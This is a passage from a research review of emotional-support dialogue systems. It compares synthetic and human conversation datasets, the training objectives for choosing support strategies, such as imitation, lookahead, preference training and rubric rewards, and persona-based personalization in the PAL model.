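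Such ratings also vary a good deal between studies. When Zheng and colleagues evaluated AugESC, their own dataset, their raters scored its helpfulness at 2.12 and ESConv's at 2.23, a gap of about 0.1 points. In Chen and colleagues' study, AugESC scored 0.7 points lower than ESConv.

### Do synthetic conversations unfold like human ones?

Readers who rate a conversation as a whole may not notice whether the seeker responds to the supporter. Gong and colleagues examined this by comparing ESConv with two partly real collections and seven synthetic ones. They generated three of the synthetic collections themselves, 2,050 conversations in all, using either one model to write both sides or two models to write one side each. The comparison does not include ServeForEmo, SSConv, AugESC or ExTES, but it covers the same ways of making data.

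Gong and colleagues used a language model to label emotions, distress and strategies, as they had for ESConv, and worked out when recovery began and whether it lasted. They also measured "coupling", or how much knowing the supporter's strategy helps predict the seeker's next emotional state when the current state is already known. This is the conditional mutual information I(X; Y′ | Y), where X is the strategy, Y the seeker's present distress (low, medium or high) and Y′ their distress in the next message. It is zero when knowing the strategy does not help.

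Some coupling appears by chance, and some appears because suggestions tend to come late, when distress is falling anyway. To remove both, Gong and colleagues shuffled the strategies among moments with the same level of distress in the same fifth of the conversation, then subtracted the coupling that remained after shuffling. They also calculated a figure using the supporter's emotion instead of the strategy.

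| Collection | Who wrote it | Ended positive | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers | 67.3% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | People performing training demonstrations | 27.7% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | Real counsellors, with clients rewritten by GPT-4o | 56.9% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o, both sides | 78.2% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | GPT-5, both sides | 48.0% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
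| SimPsyDial | Two GPT-4 models in conversation | 84.2% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | A chain of cooperating models | 88.2% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Zero-shot (Gong and colleagues' own) | One model, both sides | 60.8% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Dual Agent (their own) | Two models in conversation | 19.5% | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The third of their own collections, an early batch without set topics or lengths, used both methods. Only 7.2% of its conversations between two models ended positively.

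How the conversations end depends mostly on the instructions. Near the end, SimPsyDial's counsellor asks the client to sum up what has improved, and 84% of its conversations end well. PsychEval's prompts require resistance and shifting emotions, and its clients switch between positive and negative emotions more often than real clients do. In the conversations that Gong and colleagues generated with two models, the client often stayed distressed throughout. These conversations also tended to continue until they reached the length limit, and the client sometimes began to talk like a counsellor.

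The synthetic supporters also used a narrower range of strategies. By the model's labels, no strategy accounts for more than 24% of supporter messages in ESConv, but questions and suggestions together make up 94% of those in PsychEval. Self-disclosure accounts for 11.9% in ESConv and 2.5% or less in every synthetic collection.

Emotion coupling was significantly weaker than in ESConv in all the synthetic collections. Strategy coupling was weaker in most of them, with CACTUS and PsychEval as the exceptions. Gong and colleagues explain these exceptions by suggesting that a model that writes both sides from a plan can make the client's next message fit the supporter's strategy without either side reacting to the other. That is plausible, but it means that high coupling alone does not show responsiveness. Even ESConv's 0.039 bits is small, given that three levels of distress allow up to 1.58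 bits.

Better prompts helped only partly. Gong and colleagues generated 100 conversations with GPT-4o using the original prompt and 100 with extra instructions for each feature they wanted to improve. Recovery moved from about a quarter of the way through the conversation to 38%, closer to ESConv's 56%, and positive endings rose from 53% to 58%. But when they told the supporter to vary its strategies, the two most common still made up 78.5% of messages, down from 79.8%. Telling the client to react to the supporter's last message raised strategy coupling from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, a third of ESConv's level. They repeated the tests with three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none closed even 15% of the gap to ESConv in either kind of coupling.

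### Why ESConv is a cautious choice of benchmark

Gong and colleagues call ESConv a "conservative public anchor" for real support. Its supporters were briefly trained peers, not professionals, and its conversations are short. Private transcripts from crisis lines would be a better comparison for synthetic crisis counselling, but researchers can rarely share them. The difference in roles also explains some of the results, because a peer may talk about her own breakup, whereas every other collection in the comparison follows professional norms that discourage this. A synthetic counsellor who never talks about personal experience may therefore imitate a professional faithfully and still look unrealistic next to ESConv.

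ESConv's filter mainly kept conversations in which the seeker's distress fell, so the figure of 67% positive endings comes from chats selected for success. A synthetic dataset with more failures might resemble the conversations that Liu and colleagues discarded.

ESConv is the only fully real collection, so it is also hard to tell which of its features are typical of human conversation and which are peculiar to ESConv. Both speakers in AnnoMI are human, yet its strategy coupling is lower than SimPsyDial's. AnnoMI's conversations are staged, and many are about changing a habit rather than relieving acute distress. These are good reasons for the low figure, but similar differences in topic, length and setting could also account for some of the gap between ESConv and the synthetic collections. The failed prompt experiments are stronger evidence of a real weakness, because prompting for responsiveness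 did not produce it.

### Would someone else choose the same label?

Comparisons of strategy use assume that different labellers would give the same message the same label. Liu and colleagues' review of ESConv's labels was too lenient to show whether they would. Comparing the model's labels from Gong and colleagues' relabelling with those the supporters chose gives a rough check.

| Label | Supporters' own choice | Model's label |
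|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Others | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Providing Suggestions | 16.1% | 14.5% |
| Self-disclosure | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| Reflection of Feelings | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| Information | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 5.9% | 3.1% |

If both columns cover the same messages, as the matching conversation lengths suggest, at least 12% of the labels must differ to produce these totals. The true figure is probably higher, because opposite changes cancel out. For example, if one question is relabelled as a suggestion and one suggestion as a question, both totals stay the same.

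The shares of Reflection, Information and Restatement each fell by about half. In the closed-school conversation, one restatement could also pass for a reflection, and its label depends on whether the labeller goes by what the supporter meant or by how the sentence reads. Neither column is simply correct, but a study's figures for how often supporters use these skills will depend heavily on who labelled the data.

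Gong and colleagues did test agreement on emotions directly. Three language models labelled 705 seeker messages from ESConv, choosing from 38 emotions, and each pair of models agreed 65% to 70% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.62 to 0.68). That is reasonable agreement for so many categories, but it doesn't show whether labellers would agree on strategies, which require judging a purpose as well as a feeling.

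### The datasets side by side

The newer datasets offer more conversations and fuller descriptions of the seeker. Only ESConv records how a person said they felt afterwards.

| Dataset | Conversations | Speakers | Strategy labels | Information about the seeker | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 1,300 | Crowdworkers | 8, chosen by the supporter for each message | Problem, emotion and situation | Emotion intensity before and after, stars during the chat |
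| AugESC | About 65,000 | GPT-J on both sides, after a human opening message | None | The opening message | None |
| ServeForEmo | 3,757 | GPT-4o as seeker and supporter | ESConv's 8, chosen by a LLaMA model | Scenario and invented profile | None |
| SSConv | 3,229 | GPT-4 on both sides | Strategy and stage, with written reasoning | Persona based on a real post, with gaps filled by GPT-4 | None |

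## What is a model trained to maximize when it learns to choose a strategy?

ESConv records what supporters did and how seekers rated it, but most models trained on it use only what the supporters did. Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise a score, called the objective. In research on strategy selection, this score may depend on the human supporter's label, the star rating a seeker would probably give, a comparison between two replies, or a language model's evaluation of a simulated conversation. None of the objectives below depends on the seeker's persona or traits, though some other models add this information.

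### Copying the human supporter

Liu and colleagues took two small dialogue models, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, and trained them further on ESConv. The plain version, Vanilla, saw no strategy labels. If x is the conversation so far and y is the human supporter's reply, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training maximizes

P(y | x) = ∏ P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. For the other version, the researchers put a token for the strategy, s, in front of the reply, so the objective became

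P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × ∏ P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The first factor covers the choice of strategy, and the remaining factors cover the wording given that strategy. Suppose a seeker writes that her father has stopped speaking to her, and the model gives Question a probability of 0.4 and Reflection of Feelings 0.3. If the human supporter chose a reflection, training raises the 0.3 and lowers the combined probability of the other labels, even if a question would have helped her just as much.

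Liu and colleagues then compared three ways of supplying the strategy. Joint samples a strategy from its own predictions, Oracle receives the human supporter's label, and Random samples a label according to its frequency in ESConv. With BlenderBot, Oracle scored 6.31 on BLEU-2, against 5.45 for Vanilla and 5.35 for Joint. Oracle's higher score is weak evidence of better support, because knowing the human's strategy, such as asking a question, makes the human's words easier to predict.

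The pairwise human test is more informative. Crowdworkers compared BlenderBot versions on five questions, with 100 conversations for each pair. The table shows how often they chose Joint and how often they chose the other version. The remaining answers were ties.

| Which model was better at… | Joint against Vanilla | Joint against Random |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 52 to 35 (p < 0.1) | 53 to 35 (p < 0.1) |
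| Exploring the problem | 50 to 34 (not significant) | 54 to 37 (p < 0.1) |
| Comforting | 54 to 34 (p < 0.05) | 47 to 39 (not significant) |
| Suggestions | 47 to 39 (not significant) | 48 to 27 (p < 0.1) |
| Overall | 51 to 34 (p < 0.1) | 56 to 36 (p < 0.05) |

The overall preference for Joint over Vanilla is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the labels clearly helped only with comforting. Joint differs significantly from Random on every dimension except comforting. This makes sense, because comfort is welcome at almost any point, while advice is of little use before the seeker has explained the problem. The result for suggestions is probably stronger than its significance mark indicates, because a two-sided sign test on 48 wins and 27 losses gives a p-value of about 0.02.

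Seven of the ten comparisons are significant at the 10% level, where chance alone would produce about one. But the ten are not independent, because the same participants answered all five questions about the same chats. The difference in fluency also complicates the comparison with Random. A model that has to answer "hello" with a suggestion will write something odd, so some participants may have preferred Joint because Random's replies were strange.

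Joint beat a version of BlenderBot that had not been trained on ESConv by 73 to 20, so training on the conversations seems to have mattered more than adding the labels.

A model that imitated ESConv perfectly would give seekers the support of a briefly trained crowdworker. The objective also gives every message the same weight, so the model learns as much from a message rated two stars as from one rated five. And raters don't always prefer the human replies. In *FiSMiness*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to name the seeker's emotion, then choose a strategy, then write the reply. Human raters gave its replies 3.9 for satisfaction, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4o's and 3.3 for the original ESConv replies. By that measure, a perfect imitation of ESConv would have done worse than this model, although the raters were judging on behalf of seekers they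 had never met.

### Blended strategies and separate predictors

Other imitation models changed how the choice of strategy affects the reply. Tu and colleagues introduced one called MISC in 2022. *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes MISC as using the whole predicted distribution over strategies to guide the reply, rather than a single label. If the model gives Reflection of Feelings 50%, Question 30% and Providing Suggestions 20%, all three influence the wording. Blending suits moments when several strategies are reasonable, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards which strategy the system used.

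EmoDynamiX, the separate strategy predictor by Wan and colleagues, chooses a single label. It represents the conversation as a graph whose nodes are the seeker's emotions and the supporter's past strategies. The links between nodes show how one message relates to another, for example as a comment or an elaboration. Each of the seeker's messages gets a mixture of seven emotion categories, because people often feel several things at once. Researchers can trace which earlier messages most influenced a decision.

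EmoDynamiX still learns from the human supporters' labels, but Wan and colleagues weight each label in inverse proportion to its frequency, so training penalizes mistakes on rare labels more heavily. With the counts in the later ESConv release, the penalty for missing a Restatement would be about 3.5 times the penalty for missing a Question. This discourages the model from mostly guessing the common labels.

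### Reinforcement learning on the same labels

In reinforcement learning, a model tries replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. The score can still measure imitation. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) adopts the task that Bai and colleagues defined, in which a supporter's turn may contain several strategies. It builds two versions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All-in-One writes the whole turn in one pass. One-by-One writes a strategy and its text, then either stops or adds another, up to three.

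They also trained both versions to reason before replying. The reasoning covers the seeker's situation, how the seeker interprets it, the resulting emotion and a plan for support. Four larger language models wrote the training examples.

For reinforcement learning, the reward compares the model's sequence of labels with the human supporter's:

reward = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

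The edit distance is the number of labels one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. If the human supporter reflected a feeling and then asked a question, a reflection alone scores 0.5, and so does a reflection followed by a suggestion. A question followed by a reflection scores 0 because the order is wrong, even though both strategies match. One-by-One gets an extra point for stopping where the human did.

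Zhu and colleagues tested whether this helped over a whole conversation by having GPT-5 play seekers based on the 130 ESConv test conversations. GPT-5 also scored how far the seeker's distress had eased after each turn. A conversation counted as a success if the score passed a threshold within ten turns.

| Training | All-in-One | One-by-One |
|---|---|---|
| Several strategies allowed | 17.7% | 16.2% |
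| With reasoning | 32.3% | 26.2% |
| With reasoning and reinforcement learning | 34.6% | 40.0% |

A model limited to one strategy per turn succeeded in 13.9% of conversations. Allowing several strategies added three to five successes out of 130, and reasoning added far more. The test included no single-strategy model with reasoning and reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the later gain depends on combining strategies. The models also rarely combined strategies. One-by-One did so in 1.1% of its turns without reasoning, and the fully trained versions did so in about 8%, compared with 18.9% for the human supporters.

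Three professional annotators ranked 50 of the simulated conversations for each fully trained version and the single-strategy model. They ranked both multi-strategy versions above the single-strategy model, which supports the combined method. But they preferred All-in-One to One-by-One (average ranks of 1.66 and 2.00), while GPT-5 had scored One-by-One higher. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model all had a success rate of zero as supporters in the same test. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that supportive dialogue needs special training. It may also mean that the test suits a particular style of conversation, since raters in other studies have scored general models well.

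### Predicting the seeker's stars

The star ratings that seekers gave during the chat reflect their own experience more closely than the supporters' labels do. Cheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PAL) used these ratings in their MultiESC system. They argue that a supporter should consider both a strategy's immediate effect and what it makes possible later.

Their method borrows from A* search, a route-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. MultiESC gives each candidate strategy s a score F and picks the highest:

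F(s) = g(s) + λ · h(s)

Here g(s) is the log-probability that a human supporter would choose s at this point, h(s) is the predicted star rating if the system chooses s, and λ is a weight the researchers set to 0.7. The paper prints g with a minus sign, which is presumably a mistake because it would favour improbable strategies.

To estimate h, one component predicts which strategies are likely to follow, and another predicts the rating after each sequence:

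h(s) = Σ P(sequence | s) × predicted stars(s, sequence)

Looking ahead to the end of the conversation would involve too many possibilities, so MultiESC considers only two turns, counting the current one, and the six most probable continuations. The rating predictor was trained on the star ratings in ESConv.

An invented example with two continuations per strategy shows how this can change a decision. A seeker says his friends joke about his face. The system gives Affirmation and Reassurance a probability of 0.4 and Question 0.3, so pure imitation would favour affirmation. After a question, an affirmation and a suggestion are equally likely to follow, with predicted ratings of 4.6 and 4.4 stars, so h is 4.5. After an affirmation, the two likely continuations have predicted ratings of 4.0 and 3.8, so h is 3.9.

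| Strategy | g (natural log of the probability) | 0.7 × h | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −1.20 | 3.15 | 1.95 |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | −0.92 | 2.73 | 1.81 |

The model chooses the question because its higher expected rating outweighs its lower probability. With λ at 0.7, one extra predicted star makes up for a strategy being half as likely, since e^0.7 is about 2. But differences of a whole star are probably uncommon, because 80% of the ratings in ESConv are four or five stars, so imitation still strongly influences most choices.

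Lookahead raised strategy accuracy from 38.8% to 42.0% and the predicted rating from 3.36 to 3.85. The predicted rating comes from the same kind of predictor that the planner uses to choose strategies. The increase shows that the planner can find strategies that the predictor rates higher, but real seekers might not have given the same ratings.

Cheng and colleagues also had four graduate students play seekers from 128 ESConv conversations. The students preferred the system with lookahead in 46.1% of cases and the system without it in 32.0% (p < 0.1). The system with lookahead did better at exploring the problem (46.9% to 28.9%, p < 0.05) and at suggestions (44.5% to 30.5%, p < 0.1). The system without lookahead was slightly ahead on empathy (39.1% to 35.9%), but this difference was not significant.

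One of the paper's examples involves the seeker whose friends mock his face. MultiESC generates a message asking whether he has tried talking to them. It labels the message Question, but the message also works as a suggestion. Without lookahead, the system chooses Self-disclosure and generates "I have had to deal with a lot of bullies". In this case, lookahead also avoided a false claim, though the objective doesn't penalize false claims.

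The lookahead term is highest when the system predicts five stars from every seeker. Cheng and colleagues describe the stars as a measure of how much the seeker's distress has fallen, but the seekers rated how helpful the messages were. Someone who wants to quit his job tonight may give five stars to a supporter who cheers him on. The predictor also uses the strategies and the seeker's state without the wording of the supporter's future messages, so it can't distinguish a thoughtful suggestion from a careless one with the same label.

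### Overused strategies and preference pairs

ServeForEmo's separate strategy counsellor was meant to stop a language model from overusing a few strategies. Kang and colleagues measured this tendency in 2024 and called it preference bias. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of that study, a strong preference for certain strategies could spoil the current stage of a conversation.

Kang and colleagues used two measures. Proficiency is based on the average F1 score across the strategies, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The bias score uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. Here the competitors are strategies, and a lower score means that the model favours none of them strongly. Zhao and colleagues reprint the results for ChatGPT:

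| Version of ChatGPT | Proficiency | Preference bias |
|---|---|---|
| No additional help | 13.50 | 1.38 |
| Works out the seeker's emotion first | 9.55 | 1.56 |
| Criticizes and revises its own reply | 12.37 | 1.53 |
| Receives more examples | 16.91 | 0.82 |
| Receives the strategy from a separate planner | 21.09 | 0.36 |

Both figures got worse when the same model did more thinking, and improved when it was given outside information. The planner in the last row is a smaller Llama model trained to predict the strategy, so it corrects the bias by reintroducing imitation.

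A model with low bias can still use strategies at the wrong times. Liu and colleagues' Random model used each strategy about as often as human supporters do, but people preferred the model that selected its own strategies. A better balance benefits a seeker only if questions and reflections come when they help.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, attribute the bias to the limits of what a model knows about planning strategies. They divide cases into regions according to those limits and apply reinforcement learning with separate rewards for accuracy and confidence. The confidence reward uses entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one strategy and high when it spreads it evenly. This approach treats overuse of a strategy partly as misplaced certainty. Even a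 perfect accuracy reward would mean only that the model's choices agreed with the reference labels.

Other researchers train on preference pairs, each containing a preferred reply and a rejected reply to the same conversation. The model therefore has an example to avoid as well as the example to copy that imitation provides. If the rejected reply is often a hasty reassurance, training can directly discourage the habit of reassuring too soon.

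A common method, direct preference optimization, compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. Let r⁺ be the ratio of the new probability of the preferred reply to its old probability, and r⁻ the same ratio for the rejected one. Training minimizes

−log σ(β · (log r⁺ − log r⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. If the preferred reply has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the difference in brackets is log 4. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

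*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) applies preference training to emotional support. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that generate several candidate replies, compare them in pairs and train on the results. The prompts in Chain of Strategy Optimization separate choosing a strategy from writing the reply. In one, the model plays a psychologist who knows the support strategies well. In another, it receives a chosen strategy with its definition and writes the next sentence, usually in under 25 words. This lets researchers keep a conversation fixed and see how the reply changes with the strategy.

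The writing prompt also forbids the model from mentioning that it is an AI assistant, so the candidates can easily include replies that claim human experiences. A model may learn to prefer these replies unless the comparison penalizes them.

A model with a perfect score would favour the preferred reply in every pair. The seeker would then get a reply that a person or a model judged better than one alternative, though both replies may have been poor. Zou and colleagues also point out that comparing single replies gives little credit to a strategy whose benefit appears several turns later.

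### Scores from simulated conversations

To capture these later benefits, Zou and colleagues built a training environment with three language models. One plays the seeker, one writes the supporter's replies, and a third, the rewarder, scores each reply from 0 to 5 on empathy (E), information quality (I), human-like naturalness (H) and strategic efficacy (S). The reward for a turn is

r = (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) ÷ 2.5

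which lies between 0 and 1. A reply with scores of 4, 3, 4 and 3 earns 0.68.

The system, AFlow, explores strategies with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branches of a conversation and returns more often to promising ones. After choosing a strategy, it simulates up to three further turns and averages their rewards. Rewards of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.76 would give the strategy a score of 0.72. A question can therefore earn credit because its answer helps the supporter write better replies later. If the simulated conversation ends prematurely, the strategy scores zero.

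AFlow then treats these values like water flowing through a branching river. Each state of the conversation, s, has a flow F(s), and the probability of choosing strategy a, written π(a | s), determines how much continues down that branch:

F(next state) = F(s) × π(a | s)

The model is trained to satisfy this equation across every stretch of the searched conversations, so that rewards near the end affect choices near the beginning. If it satisfies the equation exactly, it picks each strategy in proportion to the total reward reachable through it. For example, if the rewards for the endings reachable through a question add up to 6, those through an affirmation to 3 and those through a suggestion to 1, the model picks the question 60% of the time, the affirmation 30% and the suggestion 10%.

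This keeps some variety, which should counter the overuse of favourite strategies. But a strategy's proportion depends on the total value of the endings it leads to, so three mediocre endings worth 0.5 each outweigh one good ending worth 0.9. The effect may be smaller in practice, because AFlow only approximates the exact solution, using average values from the search and a learned correction. When AFlow talks to a user, it also simulates several continuations and uses the first strategy from the best one.

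In Zou and colleagues' tests, AFlow's F1 score for strategy prediction on ESConv fell from 63.6 to 55.1 without the flow equation and to 53.5 without tree search. Human evaluators preferred AFlow to GPT-4o in 48.5% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. AFlow's strategy accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with MultiESC's 42% because Zou and colleagues used an expanded set of validation dialogues.

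The simulations extend only three turns, although the aim is to learn from the course of a whole conversation and ESConv's conversations average about 14 supporter messages. All four scores describe the supporter's replies, so AFlow could receive the full reward for replies the rewarder rated excellent, even if the simulated seeker remained as distressed as before.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoTrace*, extend the horizon to the rest of the conversation. A model judge scores each turn, and a second component estimates Q, the sum of future scores, with later turns counting for less. If p₀ is the probability of a choice under imitation, training moves the model towards probabilities proportional to

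p₀ × exp(Q ÷ τ)

where τ controls how strongly the judge's scores count. Each choice combines a strategy with the seeker's emotion and the supporter's own emotional tone. Taking logarithms gives log p₀ + Q/τ, which is the formula of MultiESC with 1/τ in place of λ. The main difference is that Q comes from a judge's scores, while MultiESC's estimate comes from ratings by the people who received the support.

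Zhang and colleagues compared several objectives on MESC, a dataset of supportive conversations with video and sound. Imitation alone reached a strategy accuracy of 61.7%. DecoupledESC, which uses preference training, reached 61.8%, and straQ*, which estimates the long-term value of strategies, reached 62.1%. EmoTrace reached 64.3%. The more elaborate objectives brought at most small gains, though strategy accuracy is a measure that favours imitation.

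### Rewards that change from turn to turn

AFlow's reward gives empathy the same weight in the first message as in the last. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, object that a person may first need reassurance, then understanding, and only later help with what to do. Their method, CARE, writes a new rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for every turn. The rubric covers three dimensions:

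- Cognitive empathy means understanding how the user sees the situation and helping to clarify it.
- Affective empathy means recognizing and accepting what the user feels.
- Proactive empathy means strengthening the user's ability to move forward.

The weights of the three dimensions, w, add up to 1. A language model scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the average scores, s:

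r = w(cognitive) · s(cognitive) + w(affective) · s(affective) + w(proactive) · s(proactive)

Suppose someone has just lost her job. In this invented example, a warm reply scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three dimensions, and a practical reply scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. Early in the conversation, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the weighted total is 0.70 for the warm reply and 0.52 for the practical one. When she later asks what to do next, the weights change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the totals become 0.46 for the warm reply and 0.72 for the practical one.

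Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the rubrics to set these priorities in two stages. They first assigned each human strategy label in conversations from ESConv and another dataset, MINT, to one of the three dimensions. A language model then wrote about 1,500 example rubrics from the conversations, the human replies and their labels. In the second stage, the rubric writer trained on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. It received one reward when its rubric favoured the reply that most annotators preferred, and another when the rubric's weights fitted the strategies in that reply.

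CARE therefore still relies on human supporters' choices, but less strictly. It learns from what an ESConv supporter did what a seeker is likely to need at that point, without requiring the model to ask a question wherever the supporter did. If the supporters often gave advice too early, the rubrics may also favor early advice.

Huang and colleagues used CARE to replace the rewards in two existing training methods, RLVER and MICA, and tested the resulting models on simulated conversations in SentientBench. RLVER's original reward came from the emotions of a simulated user. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the RLVER model succeeded in 72.3% of conversations when trained with CARE and 22.0% when trained with the original reward. The figures were 88.3% and 23.7% with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, and 30.3% and 0% with GPT-5.5.

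All three judges found a large improvement, so the model probably did not just learn one judge's preferences, but they disagreed widely about how good the result was. A perfect reward during training would mean that the scoring model rated every reply as meeting every criterion. Those replies would help the seeker only if the rubric also covered what she needed.

### Who supplies the training signal

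Among the methods in the table, only MultiESC learns from ratings that seekers gave.

| Method | Training signal | Who supplies it | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (Liu and colleagues) | Probability of the human label and reply | ESConv supporters | One message |
| EmoDynamiX (Wan and colleagues) | Human label, with rare labels weighted more | Human supporters | One turn |
| All-in-One and One-by-One (Zhu and colleagues) | Similarity to the human sequence of labels | ESConv supporters | One turn |
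| MultiESC (Cheng and colleagues) | Human labels and predicted stars | ESConv supporters and seekers | Two turns |
| Accuracy and confidence rewards (Zhou and colleagues) | Agreement with the reference label, and entropy | Reference labels and the model's own probabilities | One turn |
| *Chain of Strategy Optimization* | Preferred and rejected replies | Comparisons between generated replies | One turn |
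| AFlow (Zou and colleagues) | Scores for the supporter's replies | A language model, in simulated conversations | Up to three further turns |
| EmoTrace (Zhang and colleagues) | Human examples and estimated future scores | Human supporters and a model judge | The rest of the conversation |
| CARE (Huang and colleagues) | Scores on a rubric that changes each turn | A model judge, with rubrics learned from human labels and preferences | One turn |

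## How do models adapt the strategy to the individual user?

Researchers use the word "personalization" for three different things. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people whose presentations went badly. One is a perfectionist who dwells on small flaws, and the other is resilient but frustrated that nobody gave him constructive feedback. If a supporter tells both of them not to be too hard on themselves, the resilient one may take it as encouragement, while the perfectionist may feel that it belittles her sense of responsibility.

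A system that knew this about them could use it in three ways:

- It could choose a different strategy for each, such as Reflection of Feelings for her and Providing Suggestions for him.
- It could use the same strategy and word it differently. Both might receive the suggestion to ask a colleague for comments, put tentatively to her and bluntly to him.
- It could mention facts about them. Both might receive the same suggestion in the same tone, except that her reply refers to her sales team and his to his design studio.

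A model changes the kind of help it gives only when it changes its strategy. In user-conditioned strategy selection, the model uses the seeker's persona or traits as input when it chooses a strategy. A persona is a set of statements about the seeker, usually facts inferred from what they have said. A trait is a lasting disposition, such as extraversion.

In ServeForEmo, Ye and colleagues define personalization as adapting support strategies to a person's psychological profile and needs. In SocialSim, Chen and colleagues instead expect a tailored reply to match the seeker's specific information, which they test by word overlap. This test would miss a well-chosen question to a perfectionist if the question didn't mention her job.

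### PAL: a persona drawn from the conversation

As far as Cheng and colleagues knew, their 2022 model, PAL, was the first to use the seeker's persona for emotional support. They had found that in ESConv conversations where the supporter's messages were more similar to facts about the seeker, seekers tended to rate the supporter's empathy and relevance higher and to report a larger fall in emotion intensity. But the facts include the seeker's problem, so this may mean only that seekers like supporters who stay on the subject.

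PAL's first component, the persona extractor, is BART, a language model. Cheng and colleagues trained it on PERSONA-CHAT, a dataset in which crowdworkers were each given a few sentences describing a persona and then chatted in that role. BART learned to recover those sentences from what the worker had said.

On ESConv, the extractor starts at the third message, since the first two are mostly greetings, and keeps a running list of facts about the seeker. When one seeker writes that she is anxious because colleagues can't get their licences during the pandemic, it adds "I am worried about my job's future." Two messages later it adds "I'm studying to be a pharmacist." It reads only the seeker's messages, because it often confused the two speakers when given both sides.

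Crowdworkers checked 100 of these inferences and judged that 87.3% were reasonable, 8% contradicted the conversation, and 4% had no basis in it. Neither statement about the pharmacy student describes a trait. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their "persona" isn't quite the same as the psychological concept.

The second component is an attention step, which links the persona to the conversation. The model represents every token as a list of numbers. If D holds the lists for the conversation and P those for the persona, PAL computes

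Z = softmax(D · Pᵀ) · P

D′ = LayerNorm(D + Z)

The product D · Pᵀ measures how closely each conversation token matches each persona token. Softmax turns these values into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by P gives each conversation token a blend weighted toward the persona tokens that match it best. PAL adds this blend to the original representation, and LayerNorm keeps the numbers in a stable range. In the pharmacy student's case, the word "work" might take on some of the meaning of "pharmacist".

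PAL repeats the step in the other direction to give more weight to persona statements that fit the conversation and less to wrong or irrelevant ones. It then mixes both results with the original D, in proportions learned during training. Keeping D limits the harm from an incomplete persona.

### A separate weight for each strategy

The third component acts while PAL writes. For every possible next token, PAL calculates one probability with the persona and one without it, then combines them:

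score = P(with persona) × (P(with persona) ÷ P(without persona))^α

The weight α depends on the strategy. Suppose PAL is writing a suggestion for the pharmacy student, and the persona raises the probability of "pharmacy" from 0.02 to 0.06 while the generic word "job" stays at 0.10. The ratio for "pharmacy" is 3, so at a weight of 0.75 its score is 0.06 × 3^0.75, or about 0.137.

| Weight α | Score of "pharmacy" | Score of "job" |
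|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.375 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

At the highest weight, the specific word ranks above the generic one. The formula boosts words that fit the persona even when the persona is mistaken. If the extractor had wrongly recorded that she was a plumber, words about plumbing would also rank higher.

Cheng and colleagues first tried to let the model learn the weights, but training barely changed them from their starting values. They then set the weights by hand, using automatic scores on validation data.

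| Strategy | α | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | Too much attention to the persona would mean fewer open questions |
| Reflection of Feelings | 0 | The persona contains facts more than feelings |
| Self-disclosure | 0 | The message is about the supporter's experience |
| Others | 0.375 | Mostly greetings and thanks, but sometimes used when no other strategy fits |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 0.75 | A specific restatement helps seekers understand themselves |
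| Affirmation and Reassurance | 0.75 | Encouragement can be more specific |
| Providing Suggestions | 0.75 | Advice should suit the person's situation |
| Information | 0.75 | Information should suit the person's situation |

These weights set how much PAL uses the persona with each strategy, but they don't help it choose a strategy to suit the persona. When PAL makes a suggestion, for example, the weight is 0.75 for both a shy student and a confident manager. The formula mostly helps PAL include facts about the user in its reply.

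### Does the persona change PAL's choice of strategy?

The persona can still affect the choice of strategy in another way. PAL generates a strategy token before the reply, as Liu and colleagues' Joint model does, and its input at that point includes the persona. Cheng and colleagues compared PAL with Joint, MISC and a model they called Hard Prompt, which takes the persona followed by the conversation as its input.

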